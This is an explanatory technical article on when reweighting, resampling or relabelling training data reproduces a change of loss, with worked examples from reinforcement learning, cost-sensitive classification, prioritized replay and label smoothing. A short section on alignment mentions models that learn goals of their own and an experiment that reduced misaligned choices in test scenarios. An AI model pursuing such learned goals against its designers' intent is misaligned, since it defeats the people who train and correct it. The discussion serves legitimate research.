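# When changing the training data and changing the loss amount to the same thing

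## What would it mean for data to replace a loss?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how poorly the model does on a set of examples. The loss is a single number computed from the model's outputs on those examples. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) defines a learning task in the usual way, as the combination of a data source, a loss and a model.

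Data and loss are separate entries in that definition, but many results show that one can replace the other. A designer can often imitate a new loss by showing the model some examples more often, or by changing the recorded answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, has a form that looks like ordinary training on weighted examples. Training on people's preferences between two answers can look like classification. The algebra behind these conversions is mostly short, but it is harder to say exactly what each conversion proves.

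Many of the recent results concern language models. Such a model takes a prompt $x$ and gives a probability to every possible answer $y$. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The standard loss, called log loss or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. The loss is 0.51 when that probability is 0.6, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

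### One step of training

The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the quantity rises fastest. One training step on log loss moves the parameters by

$$\eta \sum_i w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $w_i$ is a weight on example $i$, equal to 1 in the plainest case. A designer can change four things in this sum: which examples appear, which answer each one records, how much each one weighs, and the scoring function, here the logarithm. People who talk about changing the loss usually mean the scoring function.

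Much of modern practice fits the formula. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, store every training example as a string of tokens (word pieces) with a weight on each token. Every token of raw text gets weight 1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model on recorded answers, the answer gets weight 1 and the prompt gets 0. In reinforcement learning, the answer's weight depends on its score. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, put SFT and several reinforcement learning methods into one table, where each update is a coefficient times the gradient of the model's probability. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) uses a similar formula from earlier work by Shao and colleagues, which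 includes the data source, the rule that produces the reward, and the coefficient.

The shared gradient form is weaker evidence of sameness than it looks. By the chain rule, any smooth loss that depends on the model only through its answer probabilities has a gradient of this form for some choice of coefficients. The more interesting questions are where the coefficients come from and whether anyone could have written them down as data.

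A small example makes this concrete. Take one prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. The model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a grader gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a reward being a number that scores an answer. Let the parameters be three scores, one per answer, which the model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities (the softmax function). Raising the log-probability of one answer then pushes its own score up and the other two down:

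| Answer | Probability | Reward | Gradient of log-probability, on the scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9) |

Now suppose a dataset in which the three answers occur with frequencies $q$. The average log loss on it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log \pi(y) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) - \sum_y q(y) \log q(y).$$

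The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$, measures how far the policy $\pi$ is from the dataset's frequencies $q$. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and swapping $q$ and $\pi$ generally gives a different number. Log loss is this divergence plus a term that does not involve the parameters, so the two have the same gradient, as Song and colleagues note. Training on a fixed dataset therefore amounts to pulling the policy towards the dataset's frequencies. In the example, the push on the three scores is $q - \pi$, which is zero when the two match.

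### An asymmetry between data and loss

Training minimises one function of the parameters, in which the training examples are constants. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the training objective as a function from parameters to a number, with all the training data "baked in".

Every change of data is therefore also a change of loss. New data give a new function of the parameters, and someone free to write any loss could have written that function and left the old data alone. A commenter in *formal inner alignment prospectus*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of swapping "true" and "false" in an image classifier's labels. Swapping them inside the loss, just before it computes the error, has exactly the same effect. For larger changes this becomes absurd, since a loss that imitates adding a million documents has to contain those documents. The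 equivalence is mathematically valid but not very informative, because it holds for any change of data.

The converse is a substantive question. Given a different loss, is there a dataset on which training with log loss has the same effect?

With three answers, data of any kind enter log loss through three numbers, the non-negative weights on A, B and C. The only functions on offer are

$$-q_A \log \pi(A) - q_B \log \pi(B) - q_C \log \pi(C).$$

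Suppose the proposed loss is minus the expected reward, $-\pi(B) - 2\pi(C)$. No weighting of the answers in the training data makes log loss equal to it, because the proposed loss always stays between −2 and 0, while log loss grows without limit as the probability of any positively weighted answer goes to zero. So changing a fixed dataset cannot exactly reproduce every change to the loss. The conversions in the literature either use a looser match or let the data change during training.

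### Rewards and the score identity

Reinforcement learning looks for parameters that make the expected reward large. In the example the expected reward is $J = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. Its gradient, the policy gradient, takes one line, because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y).$$

This is the average of reward times the gradient of log-probability, over answers drawn from the model. It already looks like weighted log loss with the reward as the weight. For the three answers it comes to (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15), so A's score goes down, and B's and C's go up by equal amounts.

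Many of the conversions lean on one further fact, the score identity. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over answers drawn from $\pi$ is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y)$$
$$= \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Readers can check it on the table by multiplying each row by its probability and adding up the columns. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its Spinning Up course, proves the same fact as the "expected grad-log-prob lemma" and uses it to show that subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. If rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the average push is still (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15). But answer A now has a weight of −0.5, and an ordinary dataset can't contain an answer a negative number of times.

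The identity requires the answers to be sampled from the policy whose gradient appears in it. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an older copy of it or another source, such as human writers. When training is off-policy, the terms no longer cancel, so subtracting a constant from the rewards generally changes the average step.

### Weights that move with the model

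The policy gradient averages over the model's own answers, so the data behind it change whenever the parameters do. We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of weight. Fixed weights are those a designer can write down before training starts. Model-dependent weights are those the training program recomputes from the current model at each step and treats as constants when it takes the gradient.

Treating the weights as constants changes what training does. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the log loss on each token by $p$, the probability the model currently gives that token, and uses a "stop-gradient" instruction to treat this weight as a constant. The step is then $p \nabla \log p = \nabla p$, which always pushes the recorded token's probability up. Without the stop-gradient, training would minimise $-p \log p$. When $p$ is below about 0.37, that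 function gets smaller as $p$ falls, so training would make recorded answer B, which has probability 0.3, less likely.

With model-dependent weights, the quantity being minimized may also stop being a loss in the usual sense. OpenAI warns students about this in policy-gradient training, where the program computes a weighted log-probability over a batch of samples. That quantity has the right gradient only at the current parameters, with samples from the current model. After one step it no longer tracks expected reward, and lowering it further on the same batch can ruin the policy.

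"Data can replace the loss" covers two different claims. With fixed weights, the whole dataset can be prepared before training, but when the weights depend on the model, the data has to be updated as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, those updates still require access to the reward.

### Three grades of equivalence

Writers use "equivalent" for at least three relations between training procedures. Two procedures have the *same expected gradient* if they push the parameters in the same direction on average, at every parameter setting. They have the *same optimum* if their best solutions are the same, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. They have the *same measured behaviour* if the models they produce perform alike in experiments.

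The definition of same expected gradient requires a match at every parameter setting because two methods can match at one setting and still lead to different policies. In the example with three answers, multiplying each answer's probability by its reward and rescaling the results to sum to one gives a dataset with no A, 60% B and 40% C. The push from log loss on this dataset is (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3), exactly twice the policy gradient, so with a suitable step size the first step of supervised training is identical to the first step of reinforcement learning. The later steps differ. Supervised training stops when the policy reaches 60% B and 40% C, for an expected reward of 1.4, while the policy with the highest expected reward always answers C and gets 2.

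Rebuilding the dataset after each round of training corrects the optimum. Suppose the designer fits the model to the 60/40 data, multiplies the new probabilities by the rewards to make the next dataset, and trains again. If this is repeated, the ratio of C to B doubles each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3 to 8:3, and the policy ends up at C by a different route.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse the general case, in which the program draws fresh answers only once every $S$ steps. For softmax policies choosing among a fixed set of answers, in the limit of unlimited samples, they prove that training reaches the best answer for any fixed $S$, given a small enough step size. (Their theorems assume that every answer has a positive average reward. Answer A's is zero, so the theorems don't cover the example above, though its arithmetic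 still holds.) But the speed of training can depend heavily on $S$. Suppose there are $K$ answers and the best one starts with a small probability $x$. From some such starting points, fully on-policy training stays near worse answers for at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. With $S$ on the order of $1/x$, training gets close to the optimum in about $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$ steps. For three answers and $x = 0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 steps against 460, ignoring constants. Stopping both runs at step 1,000 could therefore produce two very different models, even though both runs would eventually reach the same optimum.

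If two procedures descend fixed losses and their expected gradients agree everywhere, they have the same optimum, because their losses differ only by a constant. Their measured behaviour can still differ, because the expected gradient leaves out the noise in individual steps. Subtracting 0.5 from the rewards in the example changes no expected gradient, but it reduces the variance of a step based on a single sampled answer, summed over the three scores, from 0.63 to 0.25. OpenAI reports that such a reduction in variance makes learning faster and more stable in practice.

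Matching test scores are also weak evidence that changing the data is equivalent to changing the loss, because the two changes can produce the same scores with different gradients and different optima. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on new inputs.

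### Why alignment researchers ask

How far data can replace a loss matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to try to do what people want. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, writing about models that learn to pursue goals of their own, observe that practitioners control the loss directly but cannot directly specify the objective that the trained model develops. If some outer process, perhaps another AI system, writes a learner's training data while someone else sets the loss, the question is which of them has more control over what the learner ends up pursuing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that the main alignment methods, including those built on human feedback, all work by changing the effective data distribution. The Alignment Forum commenter goes further and denies that there is any line between bad data and a bad objective. In *Alignment Pretraining*,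 Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, to the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model without changing the training algorithm. The share of test scenarios in which the model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. They did not try changing the loss instead, so the experiment doesn't show which gives more control. In principle, someone who can write any loss has at least as much control as someone who writes the data, because they can imitate any dataset, while the data-writer can imitate a loss only when the conversion also works in that direction.

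## When is reweighting the data the same as changing the loss?

The mildest way to change a dataset is to change only how much each example counts and leave the recorded answers alone. Reweighting multiplies an example's loss by a number, and resampling changes how often the training program draws the example. An example with weight 3 contributes three times its gradient to the average, and so does one drawn three times as often. The two methods therefore have the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, which adjusting the step size can offset. Researchers relied on this fact early on to train classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others.

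### Unequal error costs

Suppose a program screens patients for a disease, with a loss of 4 for missing a sick patient, 1 for a false alarm, and 0 for a correct decision. If a patient is sick with probability $p$, raising the alarm has an expected loss of $1-p$, and staying silent has an expected loss of $4p$. Raising the alarm is at least as good as staying silent when $1-p \le 4p$, or $p \ge 0.2$. A standard classifier is designed to maximize accuracy, so its threshold is 0.5.

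Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the rule for moving the threshold by changing the data. To make a target threshold $p^*$ correspond to the classifier's own threshold $p_0$, the designer multiplies the number of negative examples (here, healthy patients) by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \cdot \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

For $p^* = 0.2$ and $p_0 = 0.5$ this comes to 0.25, so the designer keeps a quarter of the healthy patients. To see why this works, suppose 100 patients have identical symptoms and 20 of them are sick, which puts them exactly at the target threshold. Discarding three quarters of the healthy ones leaves 20 sick and 20 healthy, so a classifier trained on the remaining patients will estimate a 0.5 probability of sickness for those symptoms.

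The rule can be applied by weighting examples or by resampling them. If the learning algorithm accepts weights, the designer can give each healthy patient a weight of 1/4. Otherwise the designer has to delete or duplicate examples, without changing the mix of cases among the healthy patients. Elkan stated the rule for negatives because positives are often rare and worth keeping.

These weights are fixed because they follow from the costs and the two thresholds. A weight of 1/4 on the healthy has the same effect as a weight of 4 on the sick, up to a constant, so the rebalanced data and the cost-weighted loss have the same expected gradient. The trained classifier may still make wrong decisions, because Elkan's proof concerns true probabilities and a real classifier only estimates them.

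Elkan doubted that rebalancing was worthwhile for the methods of the time. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the class proportions mainly changes its estimate of how common each class is. For decision trees, he proved that under one known splitting criterion, the choice of splits does not depend on the class proportions. He recommended training on the data as given and then applying the 0.2 threshold to the estimated probabilities.

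### A separate cost for every example

Costs can also vary within a class. When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, for instance, it loses the amount of that payment. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, covered this case. Let $D$ be the distribution that produces examples, each with an input $x$, a correct label $y$ and a cost $c$ for getting it wrong. Define a new distribution in which each example's probability is proportional to its cost:

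$$\hat D(x,y,c) = \frac{c}{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}\, D(x,y,c).$$

Substituting this definition shows that for every classifier $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[c \cdot \mathbf{1}(h(x) \ne y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_D[c] \cdot \Pr_{\hat D}\big(h(x) \ne y\big).$$

The left side is the expected cost, and the right side is a constant times the ordinary error rate under $\hat D$. In the screening example, if one patient in five is sick, the constant is the average cost of misclassifying a patient, $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6$, and half the patients under $\hat D$ are sick. A program that never raises the alarm has an expected cost of $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ per patient. It is wrong half the time under $\hat D$, so the right side is also $1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The equation holds for every classifier, so it proves more than that the two objectives have the same optimum.

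It doesn't provide a sample from $\hat D$, though. The obvious way to get one is to sample the training set with replacement, in proportion to cost. High-cost examples then appear several times, and the copies are not independent observations. A decision-tree algorithm can treat four copies of one patient as evidence from four different patients, and grow a branch to fit them.

Zadrozny and colleagues used rejection sampling instead. The program goes through the data once and keeps each example with probability $c/Z$, where $Z$ is at least as large as the largest cost. With $Z = 4$, it keeps every sick patient and each healthy one with probability 1/4, which is Elkan's rule. It never duplicates an example, and if the original examples were independent draws from $D$, the kept examples are independent draws from $\hat D$. Because rejection sampling throws data away, their method, called costing,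 repeats the sampling, trains a classifier on each sample and averages the results.

### Sampling in proportion to the model's errors

Costs like these come from outside the model, but sampling can also depend on how wrong the model currently is. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup studied such a scheme in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020). In the kind of reinforcement learning they consider, the program stores past experiences in a buffer, and a network learns from them to predict the total future reward of an action. The network's error on a stored experience, $\delta$, is its prediction $Q$ minus a target computed from the recorded reward and a frozen copy of the network. Prioritized experience replay, which Schaul, Quan, Antonoglou and Silver introduced, draws experiences with large errors more often.

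Suppose the program draws example $i$ with probability proportional to a priority $pr(i)$, and let $\lambda$ be the average priority over the $N$ examples. According to Theorem 1, training on a loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ with prioritized draws has the same expected gradient as training on a loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ with uniform draws if, for every example,

$$\nabla_Q \mathcal{L}_u(\delta_i) = \frac{pr(i)}{\lambda}\, \nabla_Q \mathcal{L}_p(\delta_i).$$

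To prove this, we average both sides over the $N$ examples. The left side becomes the expected gradient under uniform sampling. On the right side, $pr(i)/(N\lambda)$ is the probability of drawing example $i$ under prioritized sampling, so the sum is the expected gradient under prioritized sampling.

The paper's main example connects squared error and absolute error. Squared error, $\tfrac12\delta^2$, has gradient $\delta$. Absolute error, $|\delta|$, has gradient $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of the error. If the priority is $|\delta|$, examples are sampled in proportion to the size of their error, so the average gradient of absolute error points the same way as that of squared error under uniform sampling.

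Suppose the buffer holds three experiences of the same action in the same situation, with targets 1, 6 and 6, and the network predicts 5. The errors (prediction minus target) are 4, −1 and −1. Training moves the prediction against the gradient, so a positive average gradient lowers the prediction.

| Loss | Draws | Average gradient | Prediction where training settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Uniform | 0.67 | 4.33 (the mean) |
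| Absolute error | Uniform | −0.33 | 6 (the median) |
| Absolute error | In proportion to current error | 0.33 | 4.33 (the mean) |

The last average is half the first because $\lambda$ is 2. Changing the draws reverses the direction of training on absolute error.

The last row requires weights that depend on the model. If the program froze the priorities at their starting values of 4, 1 and 1, the first step would be the same, but training would end at a different prediction. Two thirds of the draws would go to the experience whose target is 1, so minimizing absolute error would bring the prediction down to 1.

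Corollary 2 gives the reverse conversion. One loss can match the effect of another by setting each example's priority to the ratio of the two gradients. A priority can't be negative, so the gradients must have the same sign on every example. Any two losses that shrink the gap between a single predicted number and its target meet this condition. It fails when one loss moves the prediction towards the recorded target and the other moves it away.

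### The loss behind prioritized replay

Prioritized replay draws each experience with probability proportional to $|\delta|^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Since this over-represents surprising outcomes, the program also multiplies each loss by a correction proportional to $|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the correction cancels the sampling completely, and at $\beta = 0$ it does nothing. The gradient of squared error has size $|\delta|$, so the average contribution of an experience is proportional to

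$$|\delta| \cdot |\delta|^{\alpha} \cdot |\delta|^{-\alpha\beta} = |\delta|^{1+\alpha-\alpha\beta}.$$

Up to a constant factor, this is the gradient of $|\delta|^{2+\alpha-\alpha\beta}$. Training with squared error and prioritized replay in effect minimises that loss on uniformly drawn samples.

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the exponent is $2 + 0.6 - 0.24 = 2.36$. For the targets 1, 6 and 6, this moves the best prediction from 4.33 to about 4.12, closer to the outlier. This is a bias, because the network is supposed to learn the average outcome. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the poor results of prioritized replay in continuous-control algorithms that use squared error to this bias. Absolute error with the same settings has an exponent of 1.36 and a best prediction of about 5.36, between the mean and the median. Programs usually raise $\beta$ to 1 during training. With squared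 error, the exponent then falls from 2.36 to 2, so the effective loss changes even though the code for the loss stays the same.

The priorities depend on the model, but for given $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the equivalent loss is a fixed function of the error, apart from a scale factor common to all the examples. Someone could therefore write down that function before training. The derivation assumes that each priority reflects the current error. In practice, programs often use the error from the last time they sampled the experience, so the match is approximate.

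### Same average gradient, different noise

Combinations of sampling and loss that give the same average step can differ in how much individual steps vary around it. In the example with three targets, uniform draws on squared error give gradients of 4, −1 and −1, with a variance of 5.56. Prioritized draws on absolute error, multiplied by $\lambda = 2$ to equalise the averages, give $+2$ two thirds of the time and $-2$ one third of the time, with a variance of 3.56. More generally, by Theorem 2, absolute error with priorities equal to the gradient sizes has the lowest variance of all pairs of loss and priority with a given expected gradient, because every step then has the same size. The theorem applies to variance at the network's output. It doesn't guarantee the least noisy parameter updates, because the parameters' gradients also depend on how strongly the output responds to each parameter.

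To test whether the benefit comes from the sampling or the loss, Fujimoto and colleagues built two methods with the same expected gradient. Loss-Adjusted Prioritized replay (LAP) samples by error, with a minimum priority of 1, and its loss is squared error for errors up to 1 and absolute error beyond that. Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL) samples uniformly and reproduces the effect of prioritization entirely through its loss, which grows as $|\delta|^{1+\alpha}$ for large errors.

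LAP and PAL showed no meaningful difference in performance on five simulated robot-control tasks, with ten runs each. On the hardest task, which uses a humanoid body, the unmodified learning algorithm scored 6,438, and adding ordinary prioritized replay lowered this to 5,629. LAP scored 7,856 and PAL 8,266. On these tasks, changing the loss fully replaced prioritized sampling, and the improvement over the unmodified algorithm came from the different expected gradient.

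LAP and PAL have the same expected gradient on paper, and they performed the same in one set of tasks but not in a second set, ten Atari video games. LAP beat ordinary prioritized replay in nine of the games, while PAL did worse than prioritized replay in six. The average gain over the unmodified algorithm was 148% for LAP and 20% for PAL, though the medians, 24% and 7%, are much closer. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that sampling matters more here because some of the games have rare rewards or need long-range planning.

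### What reweighting does to predicted probabilities

A classifier trained on reweighted data reports different probabilities, and the change is predictable. Suppose the true probability of class $y$ for some input is $q_y$, and training multiplies the log loss on that class by $w_y$. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give the best prediction as

$$p_y = \frac{w_y q_y}{\sum_{k} w_k q_k}.$$

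With two classes, the true probabilities turn into these:

| True probability of the positive class | Prediction with weight 4 on positives | Prediction with weight 99 on positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

Anyone who reads a reweighted classifier's output as a probability will badly overestimate the risk. The distortion is easy to undo by dividing each predicted probability by its class weight and rescaling the results to sum to one.

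Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, express the same change in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Rebalancing two classes adds the same constant to every case's log-odds, so it doesn't change which of two cases looks riskier. For a weight of 4, the constant is $\log 4$, about 1.39. Suppose an investigator wants to catch as much fraud as possible while keeping false alarms below a set share of the flagged cases. An ideal classifier does this equally well before and after rebalancing, provided the investigator adjusts the threshold. Guéneau and colleagues ran simulations with logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, and found almost identical performance on this measure when they varied the share of positives in the training data from 3% to 50%.

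If the weights only shift the log-odds, a designer can leave them out of training and apply the shift afterwards. Elkan recommended this years ago, and Autor and colleagues tested it on neural networks. They weighted one class 99 to 1 against the others and compared training on the weighted loss with training on plain log loss and correcting the predictions afterwards. They scored both methods on the weighted loss. For pneumonia in chest X-rays, weighted training reached an average loss of 0.805 over five runs, and plain training with the correction reached 0.749. When the favoured class was cats in a standard set of small images, weighted training reached 0.033 and plain training with the correction reached 0.024. Plain training with the correction had the lower average loss in all seven comparisons, including one that weighted every class by its rarity. The gains in classification were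 smaller, and there were none in two of the X-ray comparisons.

The two procedures have the same optimum once the correction is in place, so the difference has to come from what the networks learned on the way. Autor and colleagues attribute it to a weaker reward for learning. As the table shows, with a weight of 99 a case with a true probability of 0.2 and one with 0.5 get nearly the same prediction, so the network gains little by telling them apart. (At very small probabilities the effect reverses, and weighted training gains more.)

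Noise may also contribute. In the image experiment the ten classes were equally common, so giving one class a weight of 99 put about 92% of the total weight on a tenth of the images. Autor and colleagues consider the classical statistical argument that unweighted estimates are more efficient. They object that, if this were the explanation, plain training would win even without the correction, whereas uncorrected predictions lose to weighted training. This objection isn't decisive, because uncorrected predictions estimate the wrong probabilities and could lose on the weighted loss however well the network had learned.

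### What one weight per example cannot express

A weight that depends only on the class leaves an ideal classifier's ranking alone. Weights that also depend on the input can change it. Guéneau and colleagues analyse a related method, local augmentation, which adds synthetic examples in chosen regions, such as near the boundary between the classes. If only positives receive additions, which make up a share $a$ of the enlarged positive class, the log-odds at a point $z$ rise by

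$$\log\left(1 + \frac{a}{1-a}\,\frac{g(z)}{f(z)}\right),$$

where $f$ is the density of the original positives and $g$ the density of the additions. Suppose half of the positives are synthetic, and at some point $g$ is three times $f$. A case there with a true probability of 0.2 moves up to 0.5, and it overtakes a case with a true probability of 0.3 in a region without additions.

With unlimited data, weighting each original positive by the expression inside the logarithm would have the same effect wherever original positives occur. But neither method improves an ideal classifier, since ranking cases by their true probabilities is already optimal. Any improvement from local augmentation must come from helping a limited model or compensating for scarce data.

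Giving each example a single weight can't reproduce some changes to the loss, even if the weight depends on the input. Suppose a patient has disease A. A diagnosis of B would be nearly harmless because the treatment is the same, while a diagnosis of C would be dangerous. A weight on this patient's record multiplies the loss for both mistakes by the same factor. Autor and colleagues point out that resampling allows more flexibility, because a program can draw the same patient several times, in proportion to different entries in a table of costs. The copies need different labels, so that some of them record B as a partly acceptable answer, because three identical copies amount to a weight of 3. Autor and colleagues get the same flexibility without changing the data by using a loss that adds up the log losses for all the possible labels, each with its own weight.

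Fujimoto and colleagues' same-sign condition is sufficient because their network outputs a single number, so the gradients of two losses can differ only in size and sign. A model that chooses among several answers has a gradient with several components, and a positive weight can change its length but not its direction. This doesn't matter for a loss that depends only on the probability of the recorded answer and falls as that probability rises, because its downhill direction is always that of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$. This is why Wu and colleagues' token weight $p$ works.

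Other losses also depend on the probabilities of the other answers. Suppose the model from the previous section gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the recorded answer is C. A step on log loss changes the three scores by (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9). A step on the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal 0, 0 and 1 changes them by (−0.288, 0.036, 0.252). No weight on this example can make the two steps match, because log loss lowers B's score and the squared loss raises it slightly. To reproduce the squared loss with log loss, we would have to change the recorded answer itself.

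## Which losses can relabelled data reproduce?

Besides weighting an example, a designer can change its recorded answer or replace that answer with a soft label, a distribution over answers. For a single prompt, let $c_y \ge 0$ be the total weight that a fixed dataset puts on answer $y$, and let $W$ be the sum of these weights. The log loss on that prompt is $-\sum_y c_y \log \pi(y)$. This loss is lowest when the policy $\pi$ matches the dataset's weighted frequencies, $q(y) = c_y/W$, so the designer can make any distribution over answers the optimum by choosing the labels. The total $W$ only sets how much this prompt counts relative to the others.

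Matching a whole loss is much harder than matching its optimum. Written in terms of the scores $s_y$ that the softmax turns into probabilities, the same log loss is

$$-\sum_y c_y s_y + W \log \sum_y e^{s_y}.$$

The labels enter only through the first term, which is linear in the scores. With $W$ held fixed, relabelling can change the loss's slope in the scores but not its curvature, so it cannot exactly reproduce a loss with a different curvature. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, use this property to argue that wrong labels leave the curvature unchanged in all the parameters of a common type of network. That inference is valid only for one layer at a time, because the scores contain products of weights from different layers.

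### Labels that move with the model

When a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the recorded answer is C, the squared-error step is (−0.288, 0.036, 0.252). Log loss cannot match this step by reweighting the example, but it can with a soft label. For a soft label $q$ with a total weight of 1, the log-loss step is $q - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the model's probabilities. The label must therefore be $\pi$ plus the squared-error step, or (0.312, 0.336, 0.352).

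This label is right for only one step. If the designer kept it, training would stop with about a third of the probability on each answer, whereas training with squared error would continue until C had all of it.

The construction works for any smooth loss on the answer probabilities. Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so the changes to the scores always sum to zero and the label sums to one. If an entry of the label is negative, a large enough $W$ makes the shift in the label small enough to remove the negative value, as long as the model gives every answer some probability. So log loss can have the same expected gradient as any such loss if the labels are recomputed at every step. But the program has to evaluate the other loss to write the labels, so the data only encode that loss's gradient.

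Focal loss needs only a moving weight. It multiplies log loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded answer and $\gamma$ is a setting, so that training concentrates on examples the model gets wrong. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, show that its gradient is the log-loss gradient times

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p (1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

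For $\gamma = 1$ this weight is 1.13 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.19 at $p = 0.9$. Focal loss also has a different optimum from log loss. If the true frequencies of two answers are 0.8 and 0.2, focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ is minimized by predicting about 0.69 and 0.31. Log loss would have the same optimum with fixed soft labels of 0.69 and 0.31, but choosing those labels requires knowing the true frequencies. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that the optimum still ranks the most likely answer first, and gives a formula for recovering the true probabilities from it.

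An entropy bonus subtracts $\beta H(\pi)$ from the loss to keep the model from becoming too certain, where the entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$ is largest when all answers are equally likely. The soft label that reproduces its step is

$$q(y) - \beta\,\pi(y)\big[\log \pi(y) + H(\pi)\big].$$

When A is the recorded answer and $\beta = 0.5$, this comes to (0.88, 0.05, 0.07) at the current probabilities. Training settles at (0.84, 0.08, 0.08), where the two unrecorded answers have equal probability by symmetry. Using (0.84, 0.08, 0.08) as a fixed label gives the same optimum.

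### Label smoothing and label noise

Label smoothing, a common technique, takes a share $\epsilon$ of the recorded answer's weight and spreads it evenly over all $K$ answers. With three answers and $\epsilon = 0.3$, a recorded A becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Keeping the label A 80% of the time, and otherwise switching it to B or C with equal probability, produces the same label on average. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) gives the matching flip probability for any $K$ and $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon (K-1)/K$. Log loss is linear in the label, so smoothing and flipping have the same expected gradient.

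Flipping labels at random matches a change in the loss only if the program decides afresh whether to flip the label each time it draws an example. If it flips the labels once and stores them, each input has one fixed label, sometimes a wrong one, which a large network can memorise.

The uniform part of the label pulls the model towards equal probabilities. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in its input, fell steadily as the share of uniform label noise rose from 0 to 1.

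Mukhoti and colleagues compared label smoothing with focal loss on calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For one network trained on small images in 100 classes, the error was 17.5% with log loss, 7.8% with smoothed labels and 5.1% with focal loss at $\gamma = 3$, while all three versions misclassified about 23% of images. On movie-review sentiment, focal loss had the largest calibration error, at 16.1%, compared with 7.4% for log loss and 4.8% for smoothing. Log loss and focal loss have the same optimum on training data with one definite label per input, so the differences between those two come from training that stops short of the optimum or from how the networks behave on inputs outside the training set.

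### When the model cannot reach the optimum

Flipping 10% of the labels in a two-class problem changes a true probability $p$ to $0.1 + 0.8p$. The new probability is on the same side of one half as $p$, so a flexible model makes the same decisions. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves this for a wide class of losses that includes log loss. It contrasts this result with a theorem of Long and Servedio that the same noise can leave a linear model no more accurate than random guessing.

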